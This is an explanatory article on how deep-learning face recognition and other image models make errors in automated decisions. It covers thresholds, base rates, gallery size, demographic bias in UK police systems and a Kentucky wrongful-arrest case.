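# Errors of deep learning and computer vision in automated decisions

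## How an image model produces a decision

Computer vision is the branch of computing that extracts information from pictures and video. Its main tool today is deep learning, in which a program called a neural network learns from examples to turn an image's pixels into an output such as a label, a location or a score. Police forces, hospitals and carmakers use these outputs to decide whom to stop, which scan a doctor should read first and when a car should brake. "Automated decision" covers all of these uses, from software that only offers a suggestion to software that acts without human supervision.

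### From camera to action

Live face recognition, in which police scan passers-by for wanted people, shows the whole path from image to action. The College of Policing's *Live facial recognition*, the official guidance for police in England and Wales, divides the technical part into six stages. The police first compile a watchlist of reference photos. A camera then films people as they walk past. Software finds the faces in the footage, converts each face into numbers, and compares those numbers with the ones from the watchlist photos. If two faces are similar enough, the system sends an alert. Trained staff look at the alert and decide whether to act on it.

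Each stage can lose or distort information. A camera that faces a window will underexpose the people in front of it, according to *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a report by the US National Academies. The detector then crops the face and shrinks it, often to 112 by 112 pixels, which is too coarse to show pores or single hairs. Human examiners prefer much larger images, because a mole that appears in only one of two photos can clear a suspect.

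Deep learning transformed the conversion into numbers. The network passes the small image through many layers of arithmetic and ends with a fixed-length list of numbers, which engineers call an embedding or a template. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015), an influential system from Google, reduced each face to 128 numbers. These serve as coordinates that should place photos of the same person close together and photos of different people far apart. In FaceNet, the squared distance between two faces runs from 0 (identical) to 4.

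Comparing two embeddings gives a similarity score. The National Academies warn against reading this score as a percentage chance that the faces match, as people often do. Each developer picks its own scale. Many use 0 to 1, but one uses 0 to 19,000. A low score is ambiguous, since a blurred photo of the right person can score as low as a sharp photo of a stranger.

The threshold turns the score into a yes or no. Some British live systems use 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to a briefing by the UK Parliament's science office, POST. Changing that number reduces one kind of error but increases another. An action rule then determines what happens after a yes. The system may alert an officer, open a gate or apply the brakes, and in some systems a person checks the result first.

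### Four tasks that look alike

Classification assigns a label to a whole image, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Object detection also locates each object, so its output is a set of labelled boxes. A detector can therefore fail in ways that a classifier cannot, for instance by drawing one box around two pedestrians.

Face verification compares one face with one claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks or a border gate checks a traveller against a passport. Face identification searches one unknown face, the probe image, against a gallery of stored ones. Most identification software, as NIST's *Relating 1:1 results to 1:N applications* explains, simply runs a one-to-one comparison against every gallery entry, sorts the scores and returns those above the threshold. (NIST is the US standards agency, which runs the main public tests of face recognition.)

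Identification searches can be closed-set, where the person is known to be in the gallery, or open-set, where the person may not be (*ScoreShield*, 2026). Real investigations are nearly always open-set. If the person is absent, every candidate returned is wrong, and *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues, 2026) names wrongful arrest as the worst outcome. A threshold offers some protection because it allows the system to return nobody. The National Academies report that criminal investigators usually search without one, so the software lists the most similar faces whether or not the right person is among them, and a human reviewer decides whether any of them match.

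### Counting the errors

A false positive is when a system reports something that is not there, and a false negative is when it misses something that is. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022) gives two examples for live face recognition. In the first, ten people on the watchlist walk past and the system alerts on nine of them. In the second, a thousand people walk past and it wrongly alerts on one. Combining the two examples into a single crowd of 1,010 gives the following counts.

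| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the watchlist | 9 true positives | 1 false negative | 10 |
| Not on the watchlist | 1 false positive | 999 true negatives | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people on the watchlist whom the system catches, here 9 out of 10, or 90%. In face searches, this is called the true positive identification rate (TPIR). Specificity is the share of people not on the watchlist whom it correctly ignores, here 999 out of 1,000, or 99.9%. The remaining 0.1% is the false positive identification rate (FPIR). Accuracy is the share of all cases the system gets right, here 1,008 out of 1,010, or 99.8%.

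Accuracy is the least useful of these numbers when the thing sought is rare. A system that flagged no one would miss all ten wanted people but still be correct about the other thousand, for an accuracy of 99.0%.

The government factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) gives a sensitivity of 89% for the system used by two British forces and, at worst, one false alert per 6,000 people with a watchlist of 10,000 images. The false alert rate on the street has been lower than that. In 2024–25, according to POST, London's Metropolitan Police received 2,077 alerts, of which 10 were false, a false positive rate of 0.0003%. These records don't include false negatives, because the system records nothing when a wanted person walks past without an alert. To measure misses, police have to put their own staff on a test watchlist and send them through the crowd, a method the College of Policing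 describes.

### Training, and what a test score promises

A network starts with random weights, the adjustable numbers used in its calculations, so its first outputs are useless. During training, the network processes a labelled image, a formula called the loss measures how far the output is from the label, and the training procedure adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The procedure repeats these steps over millions of images.

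FaceNet's loss is a good example because it is so simple. Schroff and colleagues trained on triplets: a photo A, a second photo P of the same person, and a photo N of somebody else. Writing d for the squared distance between two embeddings, they wanted every triplet to satisfy

d(A, P) + 0.2 < d(A, N)

so that the stranger is farther away than the match by a margin of at least 0.2. The loss is the shortfall. If d(A, P) is 0.9 and d(A, N) is 1.0, the shortfall is 0.1, and training adjusts the weights to pull P closer and push N away. Most of their experiments used between 100 and 200 million face images of about 8 million people.

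A network with enough weights can partly memorise its training images, so developers test it on images held out from training. For FaceNet, these were about a million photos of people who were not in the training set. However, the photos had the same distribution as the training set, including the same kinds of camera, lighting and pose.

A held-out test score estimates how the model will do on more images from the same source, but it doesn't guarantee similar accuracy on images from any other source. Even small differences between sources can reduce accuracy. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports results on new test sets for two standard collections of labelled photos, made by following the original procedures as closely as possible. The models kept almost exactly the same ranking, but their accuracy dropped significantly. The original tests were therefore a good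 guide to which model was better, but they overestimated how often the models would be right on the new photos.

In medicine the differences between sources are larger. External validation means testing a model on data from places that took no part in its development. In the systematic review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, all six studies had worse results on outside data. When one model's developers tested it on older trauma patients, its sensitivity stayed about the same (85% and 86%), but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%, which raised the number of false alarms from 6 to 30 per 100 patients without the condition.

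Performance does not always drop on outside data. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, a review of models for an eye cancer, found external results about as good as the internal ones, and in one case clearly better, perhaps because the disease progressed at a different rate in the second group of patients. However, the review included only three externally validated studies. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that only 18.8% of studies in that field had done external validation. Face recognition has a similar gap. The National Academies note that developers rarely train on images from the place where a customer will use the system.

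### How good image models are in late 2026

Specialised models are very accurate under good conditions. According to the National Academies, the best face recognition algorithms of 2023 found the right person in 99.9% of searches of a mugshot database with 12 million identities. Patrick Grother, who works on NIST's tests, said in a June 2026 talk that accuracy is close to 100%, but only with a recent algorithm, a recent and unmanipulated photo, a reasonable pose, and a person who is in the database (Liguori, 2026, *Benchmarking and Evaluation*).

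Newer general models take both text and images and do whatever visual task the user describes. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) compared six of these models with specialised models and with people on 34 visual capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the strongest overall, but its scores on six of the capabilities, each out of 100, are uneven.

| Capability | GPT-6 Astra | Earlier or specialised model | People |
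|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text in images | 98.1 | – | 98.0 |
| Object detection | 89.1 | 78.4 | – |
| Reasoning about driving scenes | 80.8 | 73.1 | 88.1 |
| Visual recognition | 77.0 | 61.1 | 98.9 |
| Locating findings in 2D medical images | 61.5 | 81.8 | – |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 57.1 | 82.0 |

Rasheed and colleagues favoured difficult benchmarks, so the comparison across each row means more than the absolute scores. General models now match or beat specialised ones on many tasks that involve recognising and interpreting ordinary objects. They fall behind when the answer must be exact or depends on rare expertise. When the researchers asked Astra, working with an image generator, to brighten a dark photo of a bowling alley, the result looked convincing but showed five pins instead of the original four.

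How bad the remaining weaknesses look depends heavily on how the test was made. On existing counting benchmarks, Astra scored 82.7, against 94.0 for people. In *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that it solved 27.5% of their counting questions, even with three attempts at each, and 65.6% of their questions overall. They kept only questions that three people had independently answered correctly, and removed those that models already answered reliably, so the result shows that Astra still fails on some questions that are easy for people, but it is little guide to how common such failures are. On the 85 visual puzzles in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), people averaged 96.1% and the best of six models scored 10.6%. Astra was not among the six.

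Different models also tend to fail in the same way. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failures by 24 models on visual reasoning tasks. When at least five models failed a task, typically 80% of those models failed for the same reason. Using a second model to catch the first one's mistakes therefore gives less protection than two independent opinions would.

### Wrong output, wrong decision, harm

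People use "the AI's error" to mean a wrong output, a wrong decision or a harm. A wrong output is a mistake by the model, such as a match between two different people. A wrong decision is one that a person or an automatic rule makes using an output. A harm is what somebody suffers as a result.

ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes a Kentucky case that involved a wrong output, a wrong decision and harm. The wrong output was a face recognition match between a check-fraud suspect and Alain Vizcay Osorio, who was not at the bank when the check was presented. The wrong decision came in 2024, when a detective had him arrested, allegedly based on the match alone. The harm was his time in jail and a prosecution that lasted until the following year. In November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit against the detective proceed, reasoning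 that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

Any of the three can occur without the others. A reviewer can catch a false match before it becomes a decision. A match can also be correct and the arrest still wrong, if the warrant behind the watchlist entry has since been withdrawn. The Metropolitan Police's 2,067 true alerts led to 962 arrests, so officers still had much to decide even when the output was correct. Either a better model or a phone call to the bank would have helped Osorio. The National Academies attribute the frequency of errors to how engineers design the system and their consequences to how people use it.

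### Stakes and degrees of automation

A decision is high-stakes when a mistake can deprive someone of life, health, liberty or livelihood, especially if the mistake is hard to undo. The stakes depend on how the model is used, so a face match that would be trivial for sorting holiday photos is grave when it supports an arrest. False negatives and false positives may also do very different harm. In a criminal search, a false negative means a lost lead, while a false positive can put an innocent person in jail.

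Automation comes in degrees. At the lowest level, the output is advice that has no effect until a person acts on it. At the middle level, the output is a default that takes effect unless someone steps in, as when a clerk approves a batch of camera-generated fines. At the highest level, the system acts without review, as emergency braking must because no driver could approve the decision in time.

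The British government places police face recognition at the lowest degree of automation. Its factsheet says that the technology "is not automated decision making", because an officer or trained operator always decides what to do with a match. This describes the rules accurately, but the rules do not determine how much weight people give a match in practice. Osorio's complaint says that the Florence Police Department's policy also treated face matches only as leads that could not establish identity on their own. If his account is right, the detective treated the match as the decision despite that policy.

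## Thresholds, base rates and the size of the search

The same face recognition model can produce alerts that are nearly all correct at one site and mostly wrong at another. The share of correct alerts depends on the threshold, the base rate (how common wanted people are among the faces scanned) and the number of faces stored in the gallery.

### Moving the threshold

Two photos of the same person usually score higher than photos of two different people, but the ranges overlap. Suppose a blurred shot of a wanted man scores 0.58 against his watchlist photo, while a passer-by who resembles him scores 0.62. With a threshold of 0.60, the system misses the wanted man and flags the passer-by. Lowering the threshold to 0.55 would flag both men and raising it to 0.65 would flag neither, so no threshold gives the right result for both.

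In a large crowd, a higher threshold therefore means fewer false positives and more false negatives. These invented numbers show this for a crowd of 100,000 that includes 20 wanted people.

| Threshold | Wanted people missed | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.65 | 4 | 1 |

To reduce both errors at once, the operator needs a better model or better photos.

Operators usually choose the threshold to hit a target false positive rate, according to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025). The target may come from a security goal or from the number of candidates that human reviewers have time to check. Many operators follow the developer's recommendation. Developers estimate the false positive rate at each threshold and gallery size from their own trials, so their advice can be wrong for a customer who scans a different population.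 A threshold also applies to only one product, and often to only one version of it, so a threshold of 0.6 may not give the same error rates after a software update.

In Britain, the police choose the threshold. The College of Policing tells forces to set it "with care" and to keep false alerts to "an acceptable level", but no law directs them on the number, according to Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars*.

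A Home Office trial at the port of Holyhead in November 2025 aimed for a false alert rate of 0.1% and used a threshold of 0.64, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*. The system scanned about 7,500 faces and raised no false alerts. At the target rate it should have raised seven or eight, so the real rate was almost certainly lower, though it could plausibly have been as high as 0.04%.

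### What share of alerts is right

An officer who receives an alert wants to know how likely it is to be correct. The false positive rate is the share of people not on the watchlist who set off an alert, so it does not give the share of alerts that are correct.

The answer comes from counting both kinds of alert. Let b be the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate. Out of N faces, N × b belong to wanted people, and the system alerts on a share s of them. The other N × (1 − b) faces belong to everybody else, and the system alerts on a share f of those. N cancels out, which leaves

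share of alerts that are right = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

The Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition cameras produced 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, ten of them false. The cameras scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The ten false alerts therefore give a false positive rate of 0.0003% of faces scanned, but they make up about 0.5% of alerts. Both are correct error rates for the same ten mistakes, although the second is more than a thousand times larger.

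Nobody knows the base rate exactly, because missed people leave no record. If the system caught 89% of the wanted people, the sensitivity in the government's factsheet, then about 2,320 of the three million faces belonged to wanted people, or one in 1,300. Putting these values into the formula gives

(0.89 × 0.00077) / (0.89 × 0.00077 + 0.0000033 × 0.99923) ≈ 99.5%

If far fewer wanted people had walked past, the system might have raised only 20 true alerts, along with the same ten false alerts from three million faces. Ten of the 30 alerts, or one in three, would then have been wrong, even though the software, the threshold and the false positive rate of 0.0003% would be unchanged.

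Something similar happened in two London trials. The Metropolitan Police put fixed cameras on Croydon's high street from October 2025 to March 2026, and British Transport Police scanned passengers at railway stations from February to July 2026. The Croydon figures come from the force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*, and the station figures from McKay (2026), *Six-Month Trial of Live Facial Recognition in London Railway Stations Nets Zero*.

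| | Faces scanned | False alerts | False alerts per million faces | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croydon | over 470,000 | 1 | about 2 | 173 arrests |
| Railway stations | over 500,000 | 1 | about 2 | no true alerts |

More than 99% of the alerts in Croydon were right, assuming that each arrest followed a true alert, while the only alert at the stations was wrong.

Police decisions explain much of the gap. The Metropolitan Police chose Croydon because it was a crime hotspot, and drew up a new watchlist no more than 24 hours before each deployment. About 61% of the offences behind the arrests had taken place in Croydon. But EC1 Echo's *Londoners wary of live facial recognition rollout* reports that British Transport Police said they had deliberately set a high bar for the kind of offender they were looking for. A short watchlist of serious offenders, few of whom may ever use the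 station, makes the base rate very low.

Missed faces are another possible explanation. British Transport Police told reporters that during the trial officers had found people wanted by the courts and made other arrests that did not result directly from an alert. If any of those people were on the watchlist and had passed a camera, the system failed to recognise them. The two false positive rates are also less alike than they look, because one false alert is too few to measure a rate well. One in 500,000 faces is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about one in 90,000 and one in 20 million.

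Larger counts also point to a very low rate of false alerts on British streets. Greater Manchester Police report one false alert from 641,533 faces. In *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the Metropolitan Police report a more recent annual count of 12 false alerts from more than three million faces.

The share of alerts that are wrong has changed much more over time, falling from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025 in the Metropolitan Police's deployment records, according to the South West Londoner. This fall is an unreliable measure of how much the software improved. The share would also drop if more people on the watchlist passed the cameras, and the 2020 figure could come from as few as eight alerts, seven of them wrong.

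### Larger galleries, more false matches

The false positive rate depends on how many stored faces the system searches. Unlocking a phone takes one comparison, but a police search takes thousands or millions, and each is another chance of a false match.

The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between two different people that score at or above the threshold. Suppose the unknown person is not in the gallery. A single comparison then gives the right result, no match, with probability 1 − FMR. For the whole search to be right, all N comparisons must give that result, and if they are independent of one another, the probability of this is (1 − FMR) multiplied by itself N times. The false positive identification rate is whatever remains:

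FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* explains that N × FMR is a good approximation as long as the result is small. For larger values it is too high. When N × FMR is 0.20, for example, the exact answer is 0.18.

The table applies the full formula to three galleries. The smallest, with 4,868 people, is the longest watchlist in the Holyhead trial. The largest is the size of the UK's Police National Database. That database holds more than 19 million custody photos, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, which describes a dispute over how strictly to set the system's threshold.

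| Photos in the gallery | FPIR if FMR is 1 in a million | FPIR if FMR is 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 4,868 | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| 180,000 | 16% | 0.2% |
| 19 million | more than 99.9999% | 17% |

A false match rate of one in a million per comparison is negligible for unlocking a phone, but not for searching a large gallery. In a gallery of 180,000, about one in six searches for people who are not in it produces a false match. In a gallery of 19 million, such a search returns 19 false matches on average, and at least one is nearly certain. Even if the false match rate were a hundred times lower, about one in six of these searches of the larger gallery would still produce a false match.

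A good record on the street is therefore weak evidence of how well the software will search a national database. The government's worst case of one false alert per 6,000 people, with a watchlist of 10,000 images, implies a false match rate (FMR) of about one in 60 million. With the same software and threshold, a search of 19 million photos would return a wrong person about 27% of the time when the person searched for was not in the database. To keep the false positive rate at one in 6,000, the operator would have to raise the threshold, and the system would then miss more of the people who are in the database.

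### When comparisons are not independent

The formula wrongly treats comparisons as independent and equally likely to produce a false match. If the gallery contains the identical twin of the person in the probe image, the system may well return the twin even at a high threshold. Siblings and cousins also look more alike than strangers do, so an FMR measured on unrelated people is too low for them. Many galleries also hold several photos of the same person, and a stranger who matches one is likely to match the others.

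Some people also have faces that resemble many others, so an average FMR can overstate how many searches go wrong and badly understate the risk to particular people. Suppose that one person in ten has an FMR of one in 100,000 and that the other nine never match anybody falsely. The average FMR is still one in a million, for which the formula predicts false matches in 16% of searches of a gallery of 180,000. The true figure would be about 8%, because the errors all fall on the same tenth of people. For each of them, the risk would be 83%.

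The formula can also fail because a significant minority of programs do more than compare the probe image with each gallery photo in turn. Some arrange the gallery in advance as a network of similar faces and search only part of it. Others adjust each score based on the others. In an illustration by NIST, adjustment changes the three best raw scores from 9.8, 6.6 and 6.0 to 10.0, 5.0 and 4.8, so a search with a threshold of 6 would return one candidate instead of three.

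Some of these programs keep the false positive rate flat as the gallery grows, which is an advantage for large databases. However, their scores are harder to interpret, and deleting a person from the gallery can become complicated. NIST advises testing one-to-many searches separately rather than assuming that they work as a series of single comparisons. The table above therefore gives buyers a reasonable first estimate for an unfamiliar product, but a trial with a gallery of the intended size is much better evidence.

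### Searches that always return somebody

A search with a score threshold can return no candidates. Most criminal investigations use no threshold, so a search returns a fixed number of candidates, however low their scores. In NIST's example, a search lists eight faces with scores from 3.142 down to 0.016. A threshold of 3.0 would leave only the top face and exclude the second, which scored almost as high at 2.998.

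When a search returns eight candidates without applying a threshold, the right face will almost always be among them if the person is in the gallery and the photos are reasonably good and recent. If the person is not in the gallery, all eight faces are wrong, so the false positive identification rate is 100% however good the model is. NIST considers this kind of search suitable when human reviewers compare the candidates, and recommends thresholds for uses such as aircraft boarding, where staff rarely intervene.

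How often the top candidate is right depends on how often the person being searched for is in the gallery. Suppose the software ranks the right person first in 95% of the searches where that person is in the gallery. If 60% of the people searched for are in the gallery, the top candidate is right in 57% of all searches. If only 20% are, it is right in 19%. A published accuracy of 95% would be true in both cases, but an investigator who took it as the chance that the top candidate was the culprit would greatly overestimate that chance.

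A larger gallery also makes the wrong candidates more convincing. The closest of 1,000 strangers will typically have about a one-in-a-thousand resemblance to the person sought, while the closest of 19 million will have about a one-in-19-million resemblance. A resemblance that close may persuade a detective, and also a witness who later sees the photo in a line-up. British police forces ran 252,798 of these ranked-list searches in 2024, according to POST.

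### Weighing the two errors

The right threshold depends on how bad each error is. NIST compares several uses. When a one-to-one face check controls drug dispensing, nearly everyone is who they claim to be. A false negative is an inconvenience, while a false positive can allow prescription drug fraud. At a boarding gate, a false negative sends a passenger to the airline's staff with a paper document, and a false positive may let a stowaway onto the plane. At a stadium with a watchlist, almost nobody who passes the camera is on the list. A false negative lets a dangerous person in, and a false positive can lead staff or police to act against a bystander.

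The expected cost of a threshold combines these consequences with their frequency:

expected cost = (number of misses × cost of a miss) + (number of false alerts × cost of a false alert)

The three cases below use the invented crowd from earlier, with 20 wanted people among 100,000. In the first, a false alert leads to a brief conversation, which counts as 1 unit of harm, and a miss counts as 20. In the second, officers tend to arrest people before checking, so a false alert counts as 10. In the third, false alerts again lead only to conversations, but the wanted people are so dangerous that each miss counts as 200.

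| Threshold | Brief conversation | Arrest | Dangerous suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 120 | 1,020 | **300** |
| 0.60 | **50** | 140 | 410 |
| 0.65 | 81 | **90** | 801 |

The lowest cost in each column, in bold, falls at a different threshold, although the model and the crowd are the same. The best threshold also depends on the base rate. If the crowd contained only two wanted people instead of 20, there would be a tenth as many misses to prevent, and even in the first case the best threshold would rise to 0.65.

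The same reasoning gives a rule for a single face. If p is the probability that the match is correct, raising an alert has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false alert, and staying silent has an expected cost of p × the cost of a miss. An alert is worthwhile when

p > cost of a false alert / (cost of a false alert + cost of a miss)

If missing a true match is 20 times as bad as raising a false alert, the system should alert whenever the probability of a true match, p, is above 1/21, or about 5%. Most alerts near that threshold would be wrong but still worth raising. The similarity score is not a probability, so operators cannot read p from it and in practice have to count the errors at several thresholds, as in the table.

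The hard part of setting a threshold is agreeing on how much harm errors do. The Metropolitan Police say that the system wrongly flagged ten people in 2024–25, and that officers did not stop four of them and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. The South West Londoner describes an earlier case in which officers held a man named Thompson for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, even though he had shown them several identity documents. Each of these incidents would count as one false alert in the force's statistics, but a threshold that is sensible for the short stops may be far too low if many stops are like Thompson's.

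Every threshold implies a judgment about how bad a miss is compared with a false alert, even if nobody has written it down. In the invented crowd, an operator who chooses 0.65 over 0.60 accepts two more misses to avoid nine false alerts, and so treats a miss as no worse than four and a half false alerts. Misses would mostly harm future victims of crime, while false alerts affect passers-by, and neither group usually has a say in the threshold.

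## Error rates that differ between groups of people

The false positive rate at a given threshold is an average over everyone the system compares, and it can be far higher for some groups of people than for others. A demographic differential is a difference in error rates between groups, such as women and men, when the same software runs at the same threshold. The difference can be in false positives, false negatives or both.

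A system's error rates can differ greatly between groups even when its average accuracy is high. Suppose one system makes errors on 5% of people in every group, and a second makes errors on 0.1% of a majority group and 2% of a minority that is a tenth of the population. The second system's error rate is twenty times higher for the minority than for the majority, but the system is more accurate than the first, both on average and for the minority.

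A differential is also distinct from discrimination in law. British law treats a practice as indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the organisation cannot show that the practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Public bodies must also consider equality when they make decisions, and can break that duty even if nobody has found a differential. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had broken this duty by failing to check whether its face recognition software was biased, though the court did not find that the software was biased.

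### From Gender Shades to the present

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru brought the problem to wide attention with *Gender Shades* (2018). They tested three companies' software for guessing a person's gender on photos of 1,270 parliamentarians from Africa and Europe. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Guessing gender is classification, a different task from face matching, so the study did not show that matching had the same fault. In 2019, NIST tested 189 face-matching algorithms on about 18 million photos. In one-to-one comparisons, false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100, while false negative rates differed much less. The size of these differences varied greatly between algorithms.

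In a 2019 follow-up to *Gender Shades*, Raji and Buolamwini found that the three companies had since cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by about 18 to 30 percentage points. But large differences remain in face matching. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by the face recognition vendor CaraComp, cites a Federation of American Scientists figure that the best-performing system as of March 2025 had a false positive rate 358 times as high for women over 65 from West Africa as for men aged 35 to 50 from Eastern Europe.

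That ratio compares only the groups with the highest and lowest error rates. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the agency's ongoing comparison of algorithms, divides people into 50 groups by five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. The ratio gives little information about the other 48 groups, and none about how often errors occur in either of the two it compares.

### The test of the police database software

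The most detailed public evidence about software that police use comes from *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute. The Home Office commissioned it to examine the Cognitec algorithm that searches the Police National Database.

The laboratory used photos of 401 volunteers, most of them from acting agencies and the rest police cadets. The gallery held about 180,000 custody photos of some 116,000 people, with equal numbers of photos of Asian, Black and white women and men. The volunteer's own photo was in the gallery in 3,513 searches and absent in 3,914.

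With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches and was almost equally accurate for every group. Testing only without a threshold would have missed the differences between groups that appeared when the laboratory applied thresholds and counted false positives.

| Threshold | TPIR, everyone | FPIR, everyone | FPIR, white | FPIR, Asian | FPIR, Black | FPIR, Black women |
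|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At 0.80, the rate for Black men was 0.4%, so nearly all of the excess for Black people was among women. The rate was also higher for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%).

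The threshold also changes how large the difference between groups looks. At 0.80, the rate of false matches for Black people was about 140 times the rate for white people. At 0.70, it was only about four times as high, but the gap between the two rates had grown from 5 percentage points to 39. The lower threshold would look fairer by the ratio alone, although it exposed far more Black people to false matches.

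At a threshold of 0.90 there were no false positives, but the true positive identification rate differed between groups. It was 97.9% for Asian, 91.3% for white and 86.9% for Black volunteers.

A false match puts someone in the database at risk, not the person in the probe image. Most false candidates belong to the same group as the person in the probe image, so whom the police search for also affects who is at risk. The laboratory estimated how the top false candidates at a threshold of 0.70 would be distributed among groups if probe images followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales.

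| Group | Share of arrests | Share of top false candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 29% |

With equal numbers of probe images from each group, Black women would have made up 37% of the false candidates. The laboratory concluded that the mix of probe images can matter more than the algorithm's bias. Even so, Black women's share of the false candidates in the table is about nine times their share of arrests. The imbalance is probably smaller in the real database, because its gallery does not contain equal numbers of each group.

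### What 401 people can show

A cohort of this size can reveal large differences but cannot measure them precisely. It included 60 Black women, each searched about ten times in a gallery that did not contain her photo. Those searches are not independent, because a woman who resembles somebody in the gallery is likely to match that person again in her other photos. The laboratory reports a standard error of 2.6 percentage points on the 9.9% rate, about twice what independent searches would give. The true rate for similar women and photos could plausibly be between 5% and 15%.

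The rates for white volunteers are even less certain in relative terms. There were about 1,600 searches for absent white people, and a rate of 0.04% appears to come from a single false positive. Liberty Investigates reported that the system produced false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. This matches the rates at 0.80, but one false positive in about 800 searches for white women is barely compatible with a true rate of 0.7%, so the ratio could be nearer 15. Chance is very unlikely to explain the whole difference between Black and white volunteers, since the test gave a p-value below 0.001.

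The photos also limit the findings, because they were mostly sharp and well posed, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, while police often search with frames from security cameras. The gallery was also about a hundred times smaller than the police database. Zero false positives in 3,914 searches is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.08%. In a gallery a hundred times larger with the same mix of people, that rate could rise to 8%. The threshold of 0.90 might therefore produce false positives in real use, and their rate might again differ between groups.

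### The dispute over the police threshold

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the Home Office published the test. According to documents obtained by Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer investigative leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

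The police argued that the higher threshold had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". They use the database to find suspects in serious crimes, and a search that returns nobody gives a detective nothing to check. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) adds that a trained user and an investigating officer must both examine each potential match, and that officers must look for other evidence before acting. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. The police reissued their training and guidance after the test.

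Critics object that the police accepted a known bias to get more leads. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, called convenience "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights" and pointed out that false matches waste police time. Nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match, so the lack of reported wrongful arrests is weak evidence that the checks prevent harm. The deputy commissioner of the ICO, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing that nobody had told the ICO about the bias, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

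The fall from 56% to 14% means that, of 25,000 searches a month, about 10,500 fewer returned a candidate. Some of the lost candidates were the right person and others were not, so the fall alone does not show how much useful information the police lost. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 cut the FPIR from 2.7% to 0.2% and lowered the TPIR by only 1.6 percentage points. If police photos were as good as the volunteers', most of the lost candidates would have been wrong. With blurred or angled photos, true matches also score low, and a higher threshold could remove many of them. To measure the loss, the police would need to count how many candidates at each threshold later proved correct.

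The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to say which threshold they use, but the Home Office says that the operational setting finds the true match in over 99% of searches where the gallery contains one. In the laboratory's results, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower achieved that rate, and those were the thresholds at which error rates differed widely between groups.

### Idemia and Corsight

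The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from Idemia, a French company, for a new national face matching service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers and gallery photos as the Cognitec test. The lowest score for a true match was 3,981 and the highest for a false one was 3,051, so any threshold between them produced no errors for any group.

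Police photos would probably narrow or close that gap, because poor images lower the scores of true matches and a larger gallery raises the highest score of a false match. Idemia's results at less favourable thresholds are therefore informative. The third system in the table below, from the Israeli company Corsight, scans crowds live. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the volunteers walked past street cameras about ten times each, and the software compared the footage with a watchlist of 180,000 photos.

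| System and threshold | FPIR, everyone | FPIR, Black women | FPIR, white women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec, 0.80 | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| Corsight, 40 | 2.9% | 10.2% | 0.2% |
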